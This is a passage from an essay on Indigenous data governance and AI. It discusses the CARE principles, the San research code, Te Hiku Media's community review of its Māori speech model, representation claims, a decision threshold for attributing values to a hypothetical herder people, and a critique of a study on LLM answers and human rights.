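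The CARE principles are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They grew out of a workshop in Botswana in 2018, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, give the reasons for them. Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles, which call for data that others can find, access, combine and reuse. A file of the herders' answers could meet all of those demands and reach every AI developer without a herder having any say. CARE adds four requirements:

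- Collective benefit: the community should gain from the data, for example through better services.
- Authority to control: the community sets the rules for data about it, including data that others hold.
- Responsibility: researchers should help the community to work with data itself, and in its own language.
- Ethics: the community judges the harms, benefits and possible future uses by its own values.

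The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to any rules a people has made for itself. It also applies CARE to data already collected. On that view, the ministry would also owe the herders a say over the 36 answers from the national survey.

The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) is more concrete. It calls for respect for the community as well as for individuals, plain language, an honest account of possible harms, and benefits such as training or paid work for translators. Researchers may not assume that the San will approve a project. In the code, the San complain of researchers who promised to show them their work before publication and didn't. If a researcher breaks the code, the San can refuse to work with the researcher's whole institution and, in extreme cases, publish the researcher's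 name in a "black book".

Applications go to the South African San Council, which cannot approve work outside South Africa, according to TRUST's *San Code of Research Ethics*. The herders would have a similar problem if their pastures crossed a border. If they have no council, the ministry can't substitute a charity's signature for a council's approval. Carroll and colleagues distinguish Indigenous nations, which hold rights over their data, from organisations that serve Indigenous people but have no sovereignty.

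### A radio station that held back its own model

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built a Māori speech-recognition model partly from its own broadcasts. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station decides whether a new version is good enough. Engineers measure the share of words each version gets wrong, which fell from 27% to 10% over several versions. Language specialists then read the transcripts, and the station puts a version into use only when they are satisfied.

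One version had a lower error rate than its predecessor and largely fixed a fault that lost words when the speaker changed. But it had become unreliable with the northern accent, in which people pronounce "wh" as "h". It transcribed *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The station is accountable to the five tribes of the far north, so its specialists treated this as a reason to hold the version back. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English recordings had weakened the link between the local sound and its spelling. They added about 90 hours of speech rich in regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed the two languages. This fixed the accent problem and lowered the error rate further.

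A developer who looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version. The community's specialists had the authority to stop its release, which matters more than being consulted. The station also controls how others use its work. According to The Spinoff, contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the station's licence forbids uses such as discrimination. ITU reports that the licence also covers outside partnerships.

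The herders don't have three decades of recordings or their own engineers, as Te Hiku Media did. But the ministry could copy the final step cheaply by paying a few herders to review each version of the advice service and letting them block its release.

### Staying off the record

The herders might not want anyone to describe them. Governments have used descriptions of small peoples to tax, move and police them. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that some hill peoples of Southeast Asia may have given up writing to keep states at a distance. Other scholars dispute how far the evidence supports this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that every missing record is a misfortune. The anthropologist Audra Simpson, who studied her own Mohawk community, defended leaving some things out of her writing in *On Ethnographic Refusal*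 (2007), partly because outsiders could use them against the community.

Some developers may soon have to make their systems refuse certain data. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes a specification with 80 mandatory requirements that sorts Māori data into three classes. AI systems may use *noa* data. Developers must consult the data's guardians before using *tapu* data. *Rāhui* data are too sacred to enter an AI system and must stay offline. Publishing something also does not amount to permission. Te Ao Māori News' *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (2026) reports that the board for that language says people have not agreed to the use of their signing in AI training just because it is publicly visible.

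The reply is that models will describe the herders anyway. If the herders refuse every survey, the evidence will still be the district officer's report from 1931 and fifty newspaper articles about violence. Erena Mikaere, an adviser to the Māori storage network, told RNZ that large AI models already give answers about the Māori world that are not necessarily true. In the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, an adviser at New Zealand's Human Rights Commission warns that some communities may be missing from the data and so not be considered.

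This reply is a good reason for the herders to consider taking part, but it doesn't entitle the ministry to overrule them. The herders will bear the harm either way, so they should choose which risk to take. The ministry should tell them plainly how models now describe them, perhaps by playing a few answers aloud.

If the herders still refuse, it would be better for the ministry to publish no estimate, label old accounts as outsiders' work, and record that the herders declined. The ministry could estimate their values from neighbouring peoples without any herder's cooperation, but that would make the refusal nearly worthless. It can still hold open meetings about its land rules, because people can argue over a rule without having their values collected as data.

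Refusal can also be partial or come later. The herders may accept a survey for land rules but forbid anyone to train a model on it, or they may agree and then change their minds. The ministry can delete a note from a prompt the same day, but removing what a model has learned from training is much harder. Herders should therefore know before they agree to training that it may be permanent.

### Who may speak for the herders

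Suppose the chairman of a herders' association tells the ministry, "We honour our elders, and we approve this survey." In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim like this one, which others can accept or reject whether or not there has been an election. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is the maker's picture of the people represented, which Saward distinguishes from the people themselves, the referent.

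The chairman is both the maker and the subject of the claim, since he puts himself forward to speak for the herders, and the ministry is his audience. The object is his description of them as "a people who honour their elders". The referent is the 300,000 herders themselves, including widows who have lost their wells. Any description of a people leaves something out, so the ministry should ask who chose this one and who gains from it.

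For Saward, a claim to speak for people is legitimate if they accept it, and go on accepting it, under conditions that let them judge it freely. Approval from the claim's audience doesn't make it legitimate, so a ministry that finds the chairman helpful still doesn't know whether herders accept him. It could ask them privately whether they know of him and whether he may speak for them about land, and check whether anyone has opposed him openly without suffering for it. Someone unelected, such as a midwife, might pass this test even if an elected chairman fails it.

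Researchers make representative claims too. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, reports that relationality, cultural expression and communalism emerged as African values at a workshop during an AI conference. The workshop's main question was what is uniquely African about AI work on the continent, and Nigatu offers the three themes for readers to reflect on. A few people at a conference can't establish the values of a continent, and a developer who copied the list into a model's instructions would be treating the themes as more than points for reflection.

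The ministry could divide the authority. Herders' representatives, including women and people from valleys whose elders are unpopular, could set conditions for visits, keep sacred matters out of the questionnaire, and see the results before publication. They could attach a reply, but they couldn't suppress a finding merely because it embarrassed them. Any herder could refuse an interview, regardless of what the representatives had agreed.

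Dissenting herders also need a way to contest the result. Before publication, interviewers could play a recorded summary in several camps and to women separately, then take objections in private for two months. The person who receives the objections should not depend on the elders. A herder who says "that isn't what I think" has not found an error if the report already shows that 30% disagree with the majority. If a herder says that interviewers skipped the women in her valley, the ministry should check its records and send interviewers back if she is right. If people disagree about what the figures mean, the report and the model's note should include both interpretations. Every correction needs a date and a named official who must pass it to the developer.

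The ministry should combine small places before publishing results, even if a herder wants to check his own valley's figure. If it published results by valley, and all eight respondents in one valley had chosen the court, their elders would know who had rejected them.

### How sure to be before saying it

The survey may still be a year away, and the ministry may have only its 36 answers. Should the advice service tell people that most herders favour the elders? Let p be the probability that this is true, b the benefit of attributing the value correctly, and c the cost of attributing it wrongly. Saying nothing counts as zero for now. The expected result of saying it is

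p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong attribution does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, then c = 9b and the threshold is 9/10. The attribution then requires a 90% probability that more than half of herders favour the elders, not that 90% of herders favour them.

The earlier estimates put p at 95% if peoples typically differ by 15 points and at 82% if they differ by 5, with neighbours averaging 50%, so the claim passes only under the first assumption. Combining the two assumptions hardly helps. If the ministry thought them equally likely before the interviews, the overall probability is almost exactly 90%, because the herders' 69% fits the larger difference somewhat better.

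The threshold depends on what the ministry will do with the claim. The cost ratios below are invented, and herders should help set the real ones before anyone sees the estimates.

| Use of the claim | Cost of error ÷ benefit | Threshold | Passes at 95%? | Passes at 82%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention it in a chat where the user can object | 2 | 67% | yes | yes |
| Pay for elders' hearings alongside the courts | 4 | 80% | yes | yes |
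| Make herders go to the elders first | 9 | 90% | yes | no |
| Close the courts to land disputes | 30 | 97% | no | no |

Saying nothing may also do harm, because a model without the herders' view may use a Western one instead. If that harm is s, the threshold drops to (c − s)/(b + c). With c = 9b and s = b, it is 80%, and the claim passes even at 82%. Anyone who wants to publish could easily use this numerical version of the argument about staying undocumented as an excuse, so the ministry should require evidence of what the model does when it has no information about the herders.

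### What to do below the threshold

In a conversation, the model can ask the user, "Who usually settles such quarrels where you live, and would you want them to hear yours?" It learns more about this user from the answer than it could from any survey. But one user can't answer for all herders, and a ministry drafting a rule has no single user to ask. Constant questions would also tire people, so the model should ask only when the answer would change its advice.

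The model can give a range. Across the two assumptions, the 95% intervals run from about 45% to 80% support, which rules out the idea that hardly anyone trusts the elders. Some readers will remember only the middle of the range, so the model should add that it is unclear whether a majority exists.

A model can also state that evidence is lacking, which is honest but helps only if its advice is consistent with that. If it then sends every user to court, its advice assumes an answer that the evidence doesn't support. It should instead describe both routes and what each would involve.

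Collecting more data is worthwhile if the answer could change the decision. If a ministry would otherwise stay silent, learning the truth for certain is worth p × b, the chance of finding a majority multiplied by the benefit of saying so. When p is 82%, this is 0.82b. If the ministry would otherwise make the claim, learning the truth is worth (1 − p) × c, the chance that there is no majority multiplied by the harm of wrongly claiming one. When p is 95% and c = 9b, this is 0.45b.

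A survey does not give certainty. Suppose peoples differ by 5 points and the ministry interviews another 200 herders in 25 clusters. About half the time, the answers will raise the probability of a majority above 90%. On average, the interviews are worth about 0.32b, so if a correct attribution is worth $100,000 to the herders, the ministry should be willing to pay up to $32,000 for them. It could pay more if it would also act on finding that most herders reject the elders.

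### When the majority's view conflicts with human rights

A well-measured value may still be one that a model shouldn't endorse. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether models with a less Western outlook also give more answers that conflict with human rights. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They put World Values Survey questions to five models without naming a country and compared the answers with those of people in each country surveyed. They used three models to classify whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, from Southeast Asia, the Arab states and Africa, and counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as one.

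GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were closest to the Western countries' answers, and BLOOM's and Qwen's were furthest from them. The table shows the share of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
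| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that representing more cultures raises the risk of discriminatory answers. BLOOM, for instance, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But their figures only weakly support a general trade-off. The "2% to 4%" in their summary is the gap in percentage points between GPT-4 and the less Western models. GPT-3.5, which was about as Western as GPT-4, violated the Universal Declaration about as often as Qwen did. It violated the Southeast Asian and Arab charters more often than BLOOM did, and the African charter about as often. The study compared only five models, so GPT-4's lead could come from its training as an assistant.

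The scoring has faults too. When GPT-4 answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although reporting an abuse is not approving of it. The judges agreed with the researchers' final decisions on 91% of a random sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right about 86% of the time.

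A universalist can accept these criticisms and still defend the main concern. When asked whether a man may beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. A universalist would say that a model that moved closer to the Tajik answers would be more representative but morally worse. The regional charters support this view, because governments outside the West wrote them and they protect much the same basic rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written human rights principles, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

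A pluralist can reply, without defending wife-beating, that societies can accept the same rights and still weigh them differently. The African charter, for example, gives more weight to the rights of groups. The two researchers who checked the sample disagreed mainly about equality and discrimination, such as whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. The judges made most of their mistakes on the same kind of answer. A developer who trained a model to avoid everything the judges flagged would be enforcing one interpretation of equality where interpretations differ most.

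The pluralist seems right about the borderline cases and the universalist about the beating. In both kinds of case, a model can report what people think without adopting their views. Reports of values that would discredit the people who hold them need extra care. A false claim that most herders would take a widow's well insults all of them, which raises c and therefore the threshold.

The ministry has to set a rule as well as describe what herders value, and both readings support the same rule for the well. Elders could hear ordinary quarrels over grazing, while any widow could take her claim straight to court. The universalist wants the widow to have a fair hearing whatever the majority thinks. The pluralist can point out that only 40% of herders want elders to decide her case, so sending her to them would not follow herders' own views. If 90% wanted elders to decide, the pluralist and the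 universalist would disagree, and the latter would still keep the court open.
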